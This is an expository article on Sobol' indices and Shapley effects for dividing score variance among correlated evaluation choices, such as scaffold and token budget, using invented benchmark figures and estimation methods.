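| Scaffold | Budget | Expected score (invented) | Independent choices | Correlated choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Small | 10% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Simple | Large | 30% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
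| Extended | Small | 20% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Extended | Large | 50% | 0.25 | 0.40 |

When all four configurations are equally likely, the mean score is 27.5. The extended scaffold adds 7.5 points and the simple one subtracts 7.5. The large budget adds 12.5 and the small one subtracts 12.5. The interaction adds 2.5 points when the extended scaffold is paired with the large budget or the simple scaffold with the small one, and subtracts 2.5 otherwise. For example, the top score is $50 = 27.5 + 7.5 + 12.5 + 2.5$.

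Each contribution averages zero. If the inputs are independent, the average product of the scaffold and budget contributions is the product of their averages, which is also zero. The interaction has a zero average product with each of them as well. Statisticians call such terms orthogonal, and the variances of orthogonal terms simply add:

$$218.75 = \underbrace{56.25}_{\text{scaffold}} + \underbrace{156.25}_{\text{budget}} + \underbrace{6.25}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

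The shares are 25.7% for scaffold, 71.4% for budget and 2.9% for their interaction.

Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', express these ideas as two numbers per input. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give the standard definitions:

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_i]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}, \qquad T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{-i})\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))},$$

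where $X_{-i}$ means every input except $X_i$. The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of variance explained by knowing one input alone. The total index $T_i$ is the share that remains, on average, when every other input is known.

When inputs are independent, an input's first-order and total indices differ only by its interactions, so a large gap between them indicates strong interactions. The scaffold's first-order index is 25.7%, and its total index is 28.6% because it also includes the 2.9% interaction with budget. For budget, the figures are 71.4% and 74.3%. The first-order indices sum to 97.1% because they leave out the interaction, and the total indices sum to 102.9% because they count it twice.

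### The same scores with correlated choices

In the correlated case, evaluators with the extended scaffold have the large budget 80% of the time, and those with the simple scaffold have the small budget 80% of the time. Coding each choice as low or high gives a correlation of 0.6. The four scores haven't changed, but the variance rises to 329 because the lowest and highest scores are now more common.

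The expected score is now 44 with the extended scaffold and 14 with the simple one. As in the earlier example, this 30-point gap includes part of the budget's effect, since switching scaffolds at a fixed budget adds only 10 or 20 points. The 34-point gap between the two budgets likewise includes part of the scaffold's effect. The table also shows the opposite correlation, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, in which evaluators usually combine the extended scaffold with the smaller budget or the simple scaffold with the larger one.

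| | Independent | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 218.75 | 329 | 104 |
| Scaffold, first-order index | 25.7% | 68.4% | 0% |
| Budget, first-order index | 71.4% | 87.8% | 61.5% |
| Sum of first-order indices | 97.1% | 156.2% | 61.5% |
| Scaffold, total index | 28.6% | 12.2% | 38.5% |
| Budget, total index | 74.3% | 31.6% | 100% |
| Sum of total indices | 102.9% | 43.8% | 138.5% |

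At a correlation of 0.6, the first-order indices sum to 156.2% because they count shared information twice. Each choice is a good predictor of the other, so each index includes much of the difference between cheap and expensive evaluations.

The total indices leave that shared information out. Once the budget is known, the scaffold is mostly known too, so the remaining variance is only 16 at the small budget and 64 at the large one. The average is 40, which gives the scaffold a total index of 12.2% of the overall variance of 329. The same calculation for budget gives 104, or 31.6%. Most of the variance disappears once either choice is known, so neither total index includes it.

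With exactly two inputs, the two sums always mirror each other. The variance left after learning the budget is everything the budget did not explain, so

$$T_{\text{scaffold}} = 1 - S_{\text{budget}}, \qquad T_{\text{budget}} = 1 - S_{\text{scaffold}}.$$

All four indices therefore sum to 200%, and if the first-order pair exceeds 100%, the total pair must fall short by the same amount.

Correlation can also lower first-order indices. At a correlation of −0.6, both scaffolds average 26 points because the extended scaffold's smaller budgets exactly offset its advantage. The scaffold's first-order index is therefore zero, even though switching to the extended scaffold at a fixed budget would raise the score by 10 or 20 points.

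These results undermine the usual ways of reading the indices. When an input's total index is small, analysts often fix the input at any convenient value and stop studying it. In the correlated example, the scaffold's total index of 12.2% might look small enough for that, yet changing the scaffold can change the score by 20 points. If every evaluator with the extended scaffold had the large budget and every evaluator with the simple scaffold had the small one, both total indices would be zero and both first-order indices 100%. An analyst reading these values in the usual way would conclude that either choice explains all the variance and that both can be ignored. Iooss and Prieur point out that fixing one dependent input also changes the likely values of the inputs correlated with it, so analysts need to redefine what it means to fix an input safely before they can use any index to decide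 which inputs to fix.

Missing data can cause a mild version of the same problem even in a planned experiment. Gringras had to drop Gemini's sycophancy results from *Safety Under Scaffolding* because a different version of the model had produced them. That left Gemini with no results on the lowest-scoring benchmark, so model and benchmark became slightly correlated. He used a type of ANOVA that counts, for each main factor, only the variance it explains beyond the other main factors. Benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variance between individual answers and scaffold for 0.5%, but all the listed shares, including the unexplained remainder, sum to only 98.6%, a gap too large to be due to rounding. The missing 1.4% is probably variance that model and benchmark explain jointly, which this method assigns to neither.

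### ANOVA for dependent inputs

The obvious fix is to change the decomposition to allow for correlation. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, keep the same kinds of terms but no longer require every pair to be orthogonal. An interaction must still be orthogonal to the contributions of the inputs involved in it, but the contributions of two separate inputs may be correlated.

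In the invented example with correlation 0.6, the scaffold still contributes plus or minus 7.5 points and the budget plus or minus 12.5. The mean becomes 29, and the interaction's variance falls to 4. The two main contributions now have a covariance of $0.6 \times 7.5 \times 12.5 = 56.25$, which enters the total variance twice:

$$329 = 56.25 + 156.25 + 4 + 2 \times 56.25.$$

The generalised index gives each input its own variance plus one copy of the covariance. With two inputs, the scaffold's index is

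$$S^{\text{gen}}_1 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f_1(X_1)) + \operatorname{Cov}\bigl(f_1(X_1), f_2(X_2)\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}.$$

This attributes 34.2% of the variance to scaffold, 64.6% to budget and 1.2% to their interaction. The shares sum to 100% and look sensible. If correlations were always positive and every configuration had been run, evaluators might reasonably accept this breakdown.

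But a covariance can be negative, which can make an input's generalised index zero or negative even when the input affects the score. At a correlation of −0.6, the scaffold's index is zero. At −0.8, the scaffold gets −29%, the budget 125% and the interaction 3%, which sum to 100% before rounding. Owen and Prieur object that an input with no effect on the score has an index of zero, so it would rank above one that has a real effect but a negative index. At −0.8, an irrelevant change of prompt format would rank above a scaffold that raises the score by at least 10 points at either budget.

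In a follow-up paper, *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013), Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur accept that the indices can be negative and suggest splitting each one into the input's own variance and the part due to dependence. For the scaffold at −0.8, the two parts are 87% and −116%. The split shows that the negative index comes from dependence, but it still doesn't give evaluators a usable figure for the scaffold's share of the variation. They also say that how the split affects the conclusions is an open problem.

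Missing combinations are a separate difficulty. The proof that the generalised decomposition exists and is unique requires every combination to have a reasonable chance of occurring. For two inputs with a finite number of levels, there must be some positive number $M$ such that

$$P(x_1,x_2) \ge M\,P(x_1)\,P(x_2)$$

for every pair of levels. In the correlated example, the rare combinations have probability 0.1, compared with 0.25 under independence, so $M = 0.4$ works. If nobody ever runs the simple scaffold with the large budget, the left-hand side is zero for that pair and no positive $M$ will do. Owen and Prieur note that the condition fails even for normally distributed inputs with any non-zero correlation, so it rules out some very ordinary cases.

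With only that one combination missing, we can still calculate a breakdown for this small example, but it isn't very trustworthy. The calculation sets the interaction to zero, which implies a score of 40 for the simple scaffold with the large budget, when its score in this invented example is 30. If the extended scaffold with the small budget is missing too, only the scores of 10 and 50 remain, and any way of dividing the 40-point difference between scaffold and budget fits equally well. The same ambiguity arises when records fall into separate blocks, for instance if every simple scaffold ran with 2 or 5 million tokens and every extended one with 50 or 100 million.

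Iooss and Prieur review several other repairs, including treating correlated inputs as a single group. This is sound if the group is independent of all other inputs, but in the example it would give scaffold and budget a joint share of 100% without showing how much each contributes.

Another approach is to remove the correlation by taking the inputs in order. If the scaffold comes first, it gets credit for everything it explains alone, 68.4%, and the budget gets the remaining 31.6%. If the budget comes first, it gets 87.8% and the scaffold gets 12.2%. These shares always sum to 100%, are never negative and don't require every combination to occur. But the scaffold's share depends heavily on an arbitrary ordering. Shapley effects avoid this problem by averaging over all orderings.

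## How do Shapley effects divide the variance?

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for how the members of a team should divide what they produce together when each member's contribution depends on who else is there. Each member's share is the increase in output when they join, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. For example, if A alone produces 10, B alone produces 20, and the two together produce 50, then A adds 10 by joining first and 30 by joining second. A's share is the average, 20, and the same calculation gives B 30.

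There are plenty of other ways to split 50. Shapley's case for this one was a proof that no other rule satisfies four axioms at once. Owen and Prieur state them for any function that assigns a value to each group of members, with zero for the empty group:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole team.
- Symmetry: two members get equal shares if each would add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them.
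- Dummy: a member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the team takes part in two ventures, each member's share of the combined value is the sum of their shares in the two.

Additivity is the axiom most open to doubt for evaluation choices. It makes sense for an evaluator who reports scores on two tests separately and wants to divide the sum of their variances. But if the evaluator adds the scores together, the variance of the total also depends on their covariance. The explained variances of the two tests then no longer add up to that of the combined score, so the axiom doesn't apply. Additivity has little bearing on a single score, so it is an odd basis for deciding how to divide that score's variance.

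The choice of rule does depend on this axiom, because some rival rules break only this one. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, describe one such rule, the proportional value. With two members, it divides the total in proportion to what each could produce alone, so the team above would split its 50 into about 17 and 33. That doesn't seem obviously less fair than the Shapley split of 20 and 30.

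The dummy axiom is less controversial, but it does not guarantee a zero share for a choice that has no effect on the score, because such a choice can still add explained variance if it is correlated with one that matters.

### Explained variance as the team's output

In sensitivity analysis, the inputs take the place of the team members, and the output to divide is the variance of the score. The value of a group of inputs $u$ is the variance that it explains:

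$$v(u) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_u]\bigr).$$

The empty group explains none of the variance. All the inputs together explain the full variance, $\sigma^2$, because knowing the whole configuration fixes the expected score.

Art Owen proposed this measure in 2014 for independent inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, studied it for dependent inputs and named it the Shapley effect. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold had described the same average over orderings by 1980, as a way to divide a linear regression's explained variance among its predictors.

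Let $d$ be the number of inputs, $\pi$ one of their $d!$ possible orders, and $P_j(\pi)$ the set of inputs that come before input $j$ in that order. The Shapley effect of input $j$ is

$$\text{Sh}_j = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\Bigl[v\bigl(P_j(\pi)\cup\{j\}\bigr) - v\bigl(P_j(\pi)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

This is the permutation formula. Many orders put the same inputs before $j$ and therefore repeat the same gain. If $u$ contains $k$ inputs, exactly $k!\,(d-k-1)!$ orders put those inputs, and no others, ahead of $j$. Collecting the repeats gives the subset formula:

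$$\text{Sh}_j = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{u \subseteq -j}\binom{d-1}{|u|}^{-1}\bigl[v(u\cup\{j\}) - v(u)\bigr],$$

where the sum runs over all groups that leave out $j$, including the empty one. With three choices, the gain from coming first has weight 1/3, the gain from coming last has weight 1/3, and the two possible gains from coming second have weight 1/6 each.

Shapley effects depend on an input only through the information it carries, so relabelling its levels doesn't change the shares. Owen and Prieur point out that the same holds for any invertible transformation. An evaluator can therefore record the budget in tokens, in the logarithm of tokens, or in dollars at a fixed price per token and get the same shares.

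A group's value could also mean the variance that remains when every input outside the group is known:

$$w(u) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{-u})\bigr].$$

For a single input, $v$ leads to the first-order Sobol' index and $w$ to the total index, and the two can differ widely. Yet both lead to the same Shapley effects, a result that Broto, Bachoc and Depecker (2018), in *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects*, credit to Song and colleagues. To see why, start from the law of total variance, which gives $w(u) = \sigma^2 - v(-u)$. Substituting this into the gain from adding $j$ to $u$ gives

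$$w(u\cup\{j\}) - w(u) = v(-u) - v\bigl(-(u\cup\{j\})\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is what $j$ adds to explained variance when it joins the other inputs outside $u$. So $j$'s gain under $w$ in any order equals its gain under $v$ in the reverse order. Since the average covers all orders, it is the same for $w$ and $v$.

### The two-choice example

Two choices have only two possible orders. The table uses the invented scores from the previous section. The simple scaffold scores 10% with the small budget and 30% with the large one, and the extended scaffold scores 20% and 50%. Variances are in squared percentage points.

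| | Balanced | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by scaffold alone | 56.25 | 225 |
| Explained by budget alone | 156.25 | 289 |
| Explained by both | 218.75 | 329 |
| Scaffold's gain if second | 62.5 | 40 |
| Budget's gain if second | 162.5 | 104 |
| Scaffold's Shapley effect | 27.1% | 40.3% |
| Budget's Shapley effect | 72.9% | 59.7% |

In the correlated case, an evaluator who learns the scaffold first has explained 225 of the 329. One who already knows the budget has explained 289, so learning the scaffold adds only 40. The scaffold's share is the average of the two gains, divided by the total:

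$$\text{Sh}_{\text{scaffold}} = \frac{1}{329}\times\frac{225 + (329-289)}{2} = \frac{132.5}{329} = 40.3\%.$$

The budget's gains are 289 and 104, which average 196.5, or 59.7% of the variance. Using remaining variance as the value would produce the same gains in the opposite order, so the scaffold would gain 40 by coming first and 225 by coming second.

That agreement is a point in favour of Shapley's rule. The proportional value would give the scaffold 43.8% if the evaluator measured each choice by the variance it explains alone (225 against 289), but 27.8% if the evaluator used the variance that remains when the other choice is known (40 against 104). There is no strong reason to prefer either measure, so it is useful that Shapley's rule gives the same shares with both.

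The scaffold's share rose from 27.1% to 40.3% even though none of the four scores changed. Like other variance shares, Shapley effects depend on both the scores and the configuration distribution, so two evaluators could report different effects for the same model on the same tasks even if they agree on every score.

A third choice makes the weights in the subset formula visible. Suppose, again as an invention, that evaluators also use one of two prompt formats, each half the time and independently of the other choices, and that one format adds four points in every configuration. Format then contributes a variance of 4. Scaffold and format together explain 229, budget and format 293, and all three choices 333. In squared points, the scaffold's share is

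$$\tfrac{1}{3}(225-0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(229-4) + \tfrac{1}{6}(329-289) + \tfrac{1}{3}(333-293) = 132.5,$$

exactly what it was before. Format gets its 4, or 1.2% of the new total, while scaffold gets 39.8% and budget 59.0%. Iooss and Prieur prove the general version: if an input is independent of the rest and its effect simply adds to theirs, its Shapley effect equals both of its Sobol' indices.

### Why the shares are never negative and sum to 100%

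Adding up is the easy part. In any order, the gains cancel in sequence. With scaffold first,

$$\bigl[v(\text{scaffold}) - 0\bigr] + \bigl[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{scaffold})\bigr] = v(\text{both}) = \sigma^2.$$

The same happens in every order and with any number of inputs, so the averages also sum to the total variance.

For non-negativity, it is enough to show that learning one more input never reduces explained variance. Take the best guess at the score from $X_u$ and $X_j$ together. Averaging that guess over what $X_j$ might be, given $X_u$, produces the best guess from $X_u$ alone. Applying the law of total variance to the better-informed guess then gives

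$$v(u\cup\{j\}) - v(u) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_{u\cup\{j\}}]\,\big|\,X_u\bigr)\Bigr] \ge 0.$$

An average of non-negative gains is non-negative. Neither step assumed that the inputs were independent or that every configuration occurs.

These guarantees deal with the two problems with the generalised ANOVA. With a correlation of −0.8 in the invented example, that method gave the scaffold −29% of the variance. The scaffold's Shapley effect in the same case is 22.2%, and the budget's is 77.8%.

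The definition also works when some combinations never occur. Suppose nobody runs the simple scaffold with the large budget, and the remaining configurations have probabilities of 0.4 for simple and small, 0.2 for extended and small, and 0.4 for extended and large. The total variance is then 336. Scaffold alone explains 216 and budget alone about 323, so the shares are 34.1% for scaffold and 65.9% for budget. The calculation doesn't need a score for the missing configuration, whereas the generalised ANOVA necessarily implied one.

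Owen and Prieur derive a general formula for this three-configuration case and illustrate it with the weight of a sea turtle. One input records whether the turtle is male and the other whether it is bearing eggs, so one combination is impossible. They concede that comparing the importance of two such inputs may seem unreasonable. The same worry applies to a scaffold that can't run with a large budget. The 34.1% is a legitimate share of the variance across the configurations that occur, but it gives no information about that scaffold with a large budget.

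### Independent choices

When the inputs are independent, Shapley effects have a simple relationship to the functional ANOVA. Let $\sigma_u^2$ be the variance of the ANOVA term for the group $u$, such as a main contribution or an interaction. Owen's 2014 result is

$$\text{Sh}_j = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{u \ni j}\frac{\sigma_u^2}{|u|}.$$

Each input gets all of its own main contribution and an equal share of every interaction it is part of. An interaction between two inputs adds nothing to explained variance until an evaluator knows both, so all of it goes to whichever input comes later in the ordering. Each input comes later in half the orders, so each gets half the interaction. An interaction among three inputs goes to the last of the three, and each is last in a third of the orders.

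In the balanced example, the interaction has a variance of 6.25, which is split equally between the scaffold and the budget. This raises the scaffold's share from 56.25 to 59.375, or 27.1% of the total variance of 218.75, and the budget's from 156.25 to 159.375.

It follows that under independence

$$S_j \le \text{Sh}_j \le T_j.$$

An input's Shapley effect includes only part of each interaction involving that input. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo, 2020) gives a tighter upper limit on the effect, the midpoint of the input's two Sobol' indices. The effect equals this midpoint when the input takes part in no interaction of more than two inputs.

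A balanced experiment gains little from Shapley effects. In the example, the scaffold's three figures are 25.7%, 27.1% and 28.6%, which are too close to lead anyone to act differently. Plischke and colleagues similarly say that Shapley effects are needed when interactions are large or the inputs are dependent.

### Correlated choices

This ordering can fail when scaffold and budget are correlated. At a correlation of 0.6, the supposed lower limit is the largest of the scaffold's three figures. The table gives the scaffold's figures across the whole range of correlations, with each scaffold and each budget always used half the time.

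| Correlation | Total variance | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| −0.8 | 64.75 | 9.7% | 22.2% | 34.7% |
| −0.6 | 104 | 0% | 19.2% | 38.5% |
| 0 | 218.75 | 25.7% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| 0.6 | 329 | 68.4% | 40.3% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 400 | 100% | 50% | 0% |

With two inputs, an input's Shapley effect is always the midpoint of its first-order and total Sobol' indices, whatever the correlation, because the input can only come first or last in an ordering. Iooss and Prieur call this pattern, in which the Shapley effect lies between the two indices, a "sandwich effect". For linear scores with two normally distributed inputs, they work out when the total index is smaller than the first-order index.

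With three inputs, the Shapley effect can fall outside the range between the first-order and total Sobol' indices. Iooss and Prieur use the model $Y = X_1 + X_2X_3$, where all three inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and the only correlation, $\rho$, is between $X_1$ and $X_3$. If $\rho^2 = 0.5$, the first-order and total indices of $X_3$ are both 25%, but its Shapley effect is 29.2%. The difference comes from the ordering in which $X_3$ is learned second, after $X_2$. An evaluator who already knows $X_2$ and then learns $X_3$ can compute the product and also gains information about $X_1$. Neither Sobol' index includes that gain, because the first-order index covers only the case where $X_3$ is learned first and the total index only the case where it is learned last. An evaluator with three correlated choices therefore can't recover the Shapley effects from the Sobol' indices.

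A looser limit does survive. An input comes first in a fraction $1/d$ of the orders and last in another $1/d$, and no gain is negative, so

$$\text{Sh}_j \ge \frac{S_j + T_j}{d}.$$

If a choice has a Shapley effect of 1% among three choices, its two Sobol' indices can't sum to more than 3%. Iooss and Prieur therefore treat an effect near zero as a sign that an input matters neither through interactions nor through its dependence on other inputs. When choices are correlated, a total index near zero doesn't justify the same conclusion.

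### How correlation pulls the shares together

The two Gaussian inputs also show what a stronger correlation does. Suppose the score is $Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1X_1 + \beta_2X_2$, where the inputs have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$. Subtracting one of Iooss and Prieur's formulas from the other gives the gap between the two shares, in units of variance:

$$\sigma^2(\text{Sh}_1 - \text{Sh}_2) = (1-\rho^2)\bigl(\beta_1^2\sigma_1^2 - \beta_2^2\sigma_2^2\bigr).$$

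The factor $1-\rho^2$ shrinks the gap as the correlation moves away from zero. The invented scores follow the same pattern, although they aren't Gaussian and include an interaction. The budget's share exceeds the scaffold's by 100 squared points when the two are independent and by 64 when their correlation is 0.6 or −0.6.

The percentages follow a less simple pattern, because correlation also changes the total variance. When both inputs push the score in the same direction, a positive correlation raises the total and the percentages move steadily towards 50. A negative correlation lowers the total, at first proportionally faster than the gap between the two inputs' contributions closes, so the percentages move apart before they converge. In one of Iooss and Prieur's examples, the coefficients are equal and the second input has twice the standard deviation of the first. Their formulas give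 the first input 20% under independence, 33.9% at a correlation of 0.5 and 12.5% at −0.5. The scaffold's share in the table likewise drops to 19.2% before it rises to 50%. Owen and Prieur remark that in the Gaussian case the shares converge steadily on one half as the correlation strengthens, but this is true only when the correlation reinforces the two effects.

Nonlinear scores can depart from the pattern even then. Owen and Prieur consider the exponential of a weighted sum of two Gaussian inputs, and with weights of 2 and 1, their formula gives the stronger input 67.6% of the variance under independence and 73.0% at a correlation of 0.8. Its share falls quickly to 50% only at very high correlations. Something similar might happen with a long attack in which better scaffolds and larger budgets multiply the chance of success, but there don't seem to be any measurements to test this.

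When two inputs are perfectly dependent, so that each determines the other, Owen and Prieur show that they get equal Shapley effects, however the score depends on them. The two inputs carry the same information, so they add the same amount to any group of other inputs, and Shapley effects give equal shares to inputs that do this. Their most extreme example is $f = 10^6x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1 = 10^6x_2$. The first input has a far larger coefficient and varies far more, but each input gets exactly half the variance because either one alone determines the score.

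If a laboratory always pairs the extended scaffold with the large budget and the simple scaffold with the small budget, scaffold and budget each get 50% of the variance, regardless of which one improved the scores.

Equal treatment also makes the shares sensitive to how an evaluator divides a configuration into choices. Suppose that in the example with a correlation of 0.6, only the extended scaffold has compaction, and somebody records compaction as a third choice. Scaffold and compaction now determine each other, so each gets the same share, 24.8%. Their combined share is 49.6%, up from 40.3% when one entry covered both, and the budget's share drops from 59.7% to 50.4%, even though the evaluations are the same. This seems to me a more practical worry than additivity, because records of scaffolds can easily include several entries that always go together. Anyone reporting Shapley effects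 should settle the list of choices before calculating them.

### Interaction and correlation in one number

Under independence, the equally divided part of the variance was pure interaction. Plischke and colleagues give a formula that extends this accounting to dependent inputs. With two choices, it starts from a joint term, the difference between what the choices explain together and the sum of what they explain separately. Each choice then receives its own explained variance plus half the joint term. For the example with a correlation of 0.6, the joint term is

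$$329 - 225 - 289 = -185,$$

so the scaffold gets $225 - 92.5 = 132.5$, as before.

The joint term is negative because the dependence between the two choices subtracts more than their interaction adds. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) separates the two effects by finding the best approximation to the score that sums a separate contribution from each choice, with no interaction. The variance this approximation leaves unexplained is the interaction's part, here +4. Dependence accounts for the rest. The part of each contribution's variance that the other choice could predict subtracts 76.5 in total, and twice the covariance between the contributions subtracts another 112.5. The joint term is therefore −185.

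A Shapley effect contains only their sum, and quite different situations can have the same sum. König and colleagues construct a pair of Gaussian cases with identical explained variances. One has no interaction and no correlation, and the other has both, in amounts that cancel. The same thing can happen with evaluation choices, as in these invented scores:

| Scaffold | Budget | Model A: score | Model A: probability | Model B: score | Model B: probability |
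|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Small | 10% | 1/4 | 10% | 1/3 |
| Simple | Large | 30% | 1/4 | 10% | 1/6 |
| Extended | Small | 30% | 1/4 | 10% | 1/6 |
| Extended | Large | 50% | 1/4 | 50% | 1/3 |

For both models, scaffold alone explains half the variance, budget alone explains half, and together they explain all of it, so the Shapley effects are 50% each. But either improvement raises Model A's score by 20 points regardless of the other choice, while neither raises Model B's score without the other. For Model B, the interaction adds 88.9 to the joint term and dependence subtracts the same amount. An evaluator with money for only one improvement would need to know whether it raises the score on its own, which the Shapley effects don't show.

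Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) list this as a limitation in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*. Hirono and Goda (2026) present it more favourably in *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs*. They say the effects allocate the combined contribution of interaction and dependence, which is useful when dependence is an essential feature of the problem. Whether it is essential depends on the question. Someone trying to explain why published scores for a model disagree wants to include the habit of pairing good scaffolds with large budgets, since it is part of the explanation, but the same habit gets in the way when deciding how to run the next test.

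A measure designed for interactions doesn't necessarily help. *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification* extends the Shapley effect from single inputs to groups and proposes the result as a measure of interactions between dependent inputs. With only two choices, the index for the pair is the joint term. It would be zero for both Model A and Model B, although Model B's improvements work only in combination. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, it would be −56% of the variance, although the interaction is small and positive.

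*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) offers a more promising approach. It measures pure interaction by calculating the ordinary Sobol' indices as if the inputs were independent, while keeping each input's own distribution. For the models above, this means giving all four configurations equal probability. The interaction then accounts for none of Model A's variance and a third of Model B's, a difference the Shapley effects did not show. However, the calculation needs the expected score in every configuration, and evaluators are least likely to have run the simple scaffold with a large budget or the extended scaffold with a small one.

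## How are Shapley effects estimated when new evaluations can be run?

An evaluator who can run new tests can run either every feasible configuration or a random sample of them. With two or three choices at a few levels each, running everything is simpler, cheaper and more accurate. Most of the statistical literature is about sampling because it typically deals with computer simulations that have too many numerical inputs to try every combination. An evaluator with a long list of choices has the same problem. However, a popular sampling shortcut for independent inputs gives wrong shares when the choices are correlated, and the error can't be detected from the results.

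Statisticians measure how much computation these methods need by counting evaluations of $f$, the expected score. For a benchmark, one evaluation of $f$, called a test run here, means attempting every task, usually several times, under one configuration. The sampling formulas below treat the average score from a test run as the exact expected score, although some noise remains in practice.

### Drawing configurations from the right distribution

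A Shapley effect is an average of differences between group values, so estimating it requires estimating those values. One such value is the average variance that remains when the budget is known but the scaffold isn't. An evaluator can estimate it by conditional sampling, which means drawing a budget from $P$, holding it fixed, and then drawing several scaffolds from their distribution given that budget.

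In the invented example, the simple scaffold scores 10% with the small budget and 30% with the large one, and the extended scaffold scores 20% and 50%. When the correlation is 0.6, an evaluator who has drawn the large budget should draw the extended scaffold with probability 0.8 and the simple one with probability 0.2. If $P$ is a table of configurations and their probabilities, the evaluator can do this by keeping the rows that match the fixed choices and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one.

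When the inputs are independent, we can draw two configurations $x$ and $y$ separately and combine the scaffold from $y$ with the budget from $x$. This hybrid has the same distribution as any other draw from $P$, so two ordinary draws can supply the comparisons for every group of inputs.

This fails when the choices are correlated, because the hybrid's scaffold and budget come from different draws and are therefore independent. In the example, the two unusual pairings (simple with large, extended with small) make up 20% of real configurations but 50% of hybrids. Swapping can also produce a configuration that doesn't exist. In the earlier variant where nobody runs the simple scaffold with the large budget, 16% of the hybrids would have that combination.

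With a correlation of 0.6, using hybrids gives 62.5 squared points for the variance left after learning the budget, when the correct figure is 40. An evaluator who swapped coordinates throughout would attribute 34.8% of the variance to the scaffold and 65.2% to the budget, when the correct shares are 40.3% and 59.7%. The usual checks would miss this error because the incorrect shares are also non-negative and sum to 100%.

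### Double Monte Carlo and pick-freeze

Two standard estimators turn conditional draws into group values. Double Monte Carlo, which Song and colleagues used in their original algorithm, estimates the remaining variance $w(u)$. It draws the inputs outside $u$, holds them fixed, draws the inputs in $u$ three times, and takes the sample variance of the three scores. With $N$ such draws, the estimate is

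$$\widehat{w}(u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Bigl(f\bigl(x_{-u}^{(n)},x_u^{(n,k)}\bigr)-\bar f^{(n)}\Bigr)^2,$$

where $\bar f^{(n)}$ is the mean of the three scores. Suppose the evaluator draws the large budget and then the extended scaffold twice and the simple one once. The scores are 50, 50 and 30, and their sample variance is 133.3. Other draws give zero because all three scaffolds are the same. Over many draws, the average settles at 40.

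The pick-freeze estimator needs only two test runs per draw. It picks values for the inputs in $u$, freezes them, and completes the configuration twice, independently each time. Given the frozen inputs, the two scores are independent and have the same mean, so their product has an expected value equal to the square of that mean. This leads to an estimate of the explained variance,

$$\widehat{v}(u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f\bigl(x_u^{(n)},x_{-u}^{(n,1)}\bigr)\,f\bigl(x_u^{(n)},x_{-u}^{(n,2)}\bigr)-\mu^2.$$

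Broto and colleagues extended the pick-freeze estimator to dependent inputs, but found double Monte Carlo more accurate for the same number of test runs. Even with two independent Gaussian inputs, the pick-freeze estimate had more than three times the variance of the double Monte Carlo estimate.

Part of the reason is that the formula subtracts one large number from another. In the invented example, the mean score is 29, so $\mu^2$ is 841, while the scaffold explains a variance of only 225. This explained variance and the remaining 104 add up to the total of 329, so an evaluator who knows the total needs to estimate only one of them. The next table gives the standard deviation of a single draw for several estimators.

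| Estimator | Test runs per draw | Quantity estimated | Standard deviation of one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-freeze product | 2 | 225 | 1,030 |
| Pick-freeze product, mean score subtracted first | 2 | 225 | 243 |
| Half the squared difference | 2 | 104 | 167 |
| Double Monte Carlo | 3 | 104 | 123 |

Subtracting the mean score before multiplying removes most of the problem. Taking half the squared difference between the two scores does too, and this estimates the remaining variance directly. The algorithm described below is based on this squared difference. Double Monte Carlo performs only slightly better than the squared difference here, after allowing for its extra test run.

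### Combining the groups

To turn the group values into shares, Song and colleagues applied the permutation formula to a random sample of orderings. Each estimated group value is used twice, to calculate the gain from the input just added and the gain from the next one. With three inputs and double Monte Carlo, one ordering takes six test runs, three for the group of one input and three for the group of two. The total variance is estimated separately. Broto and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of test runs, it is best to make one draw per group and use as many orderings as possible.

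Their own procedure instead estimates each group's value once and uses it in every input's share, so each draw informs all the shares rather than only two. They also find that if draws for different groups are equally noisy, a good rule is to divide the draws equally among the group sizes. A study with ten inputs has ten groups of one input but 252 groups of five, so each single input gets about 25 times as many draws as each group of five. With three inputs, there are three single inputs and three pairs, and all six groups get the same number of draws.

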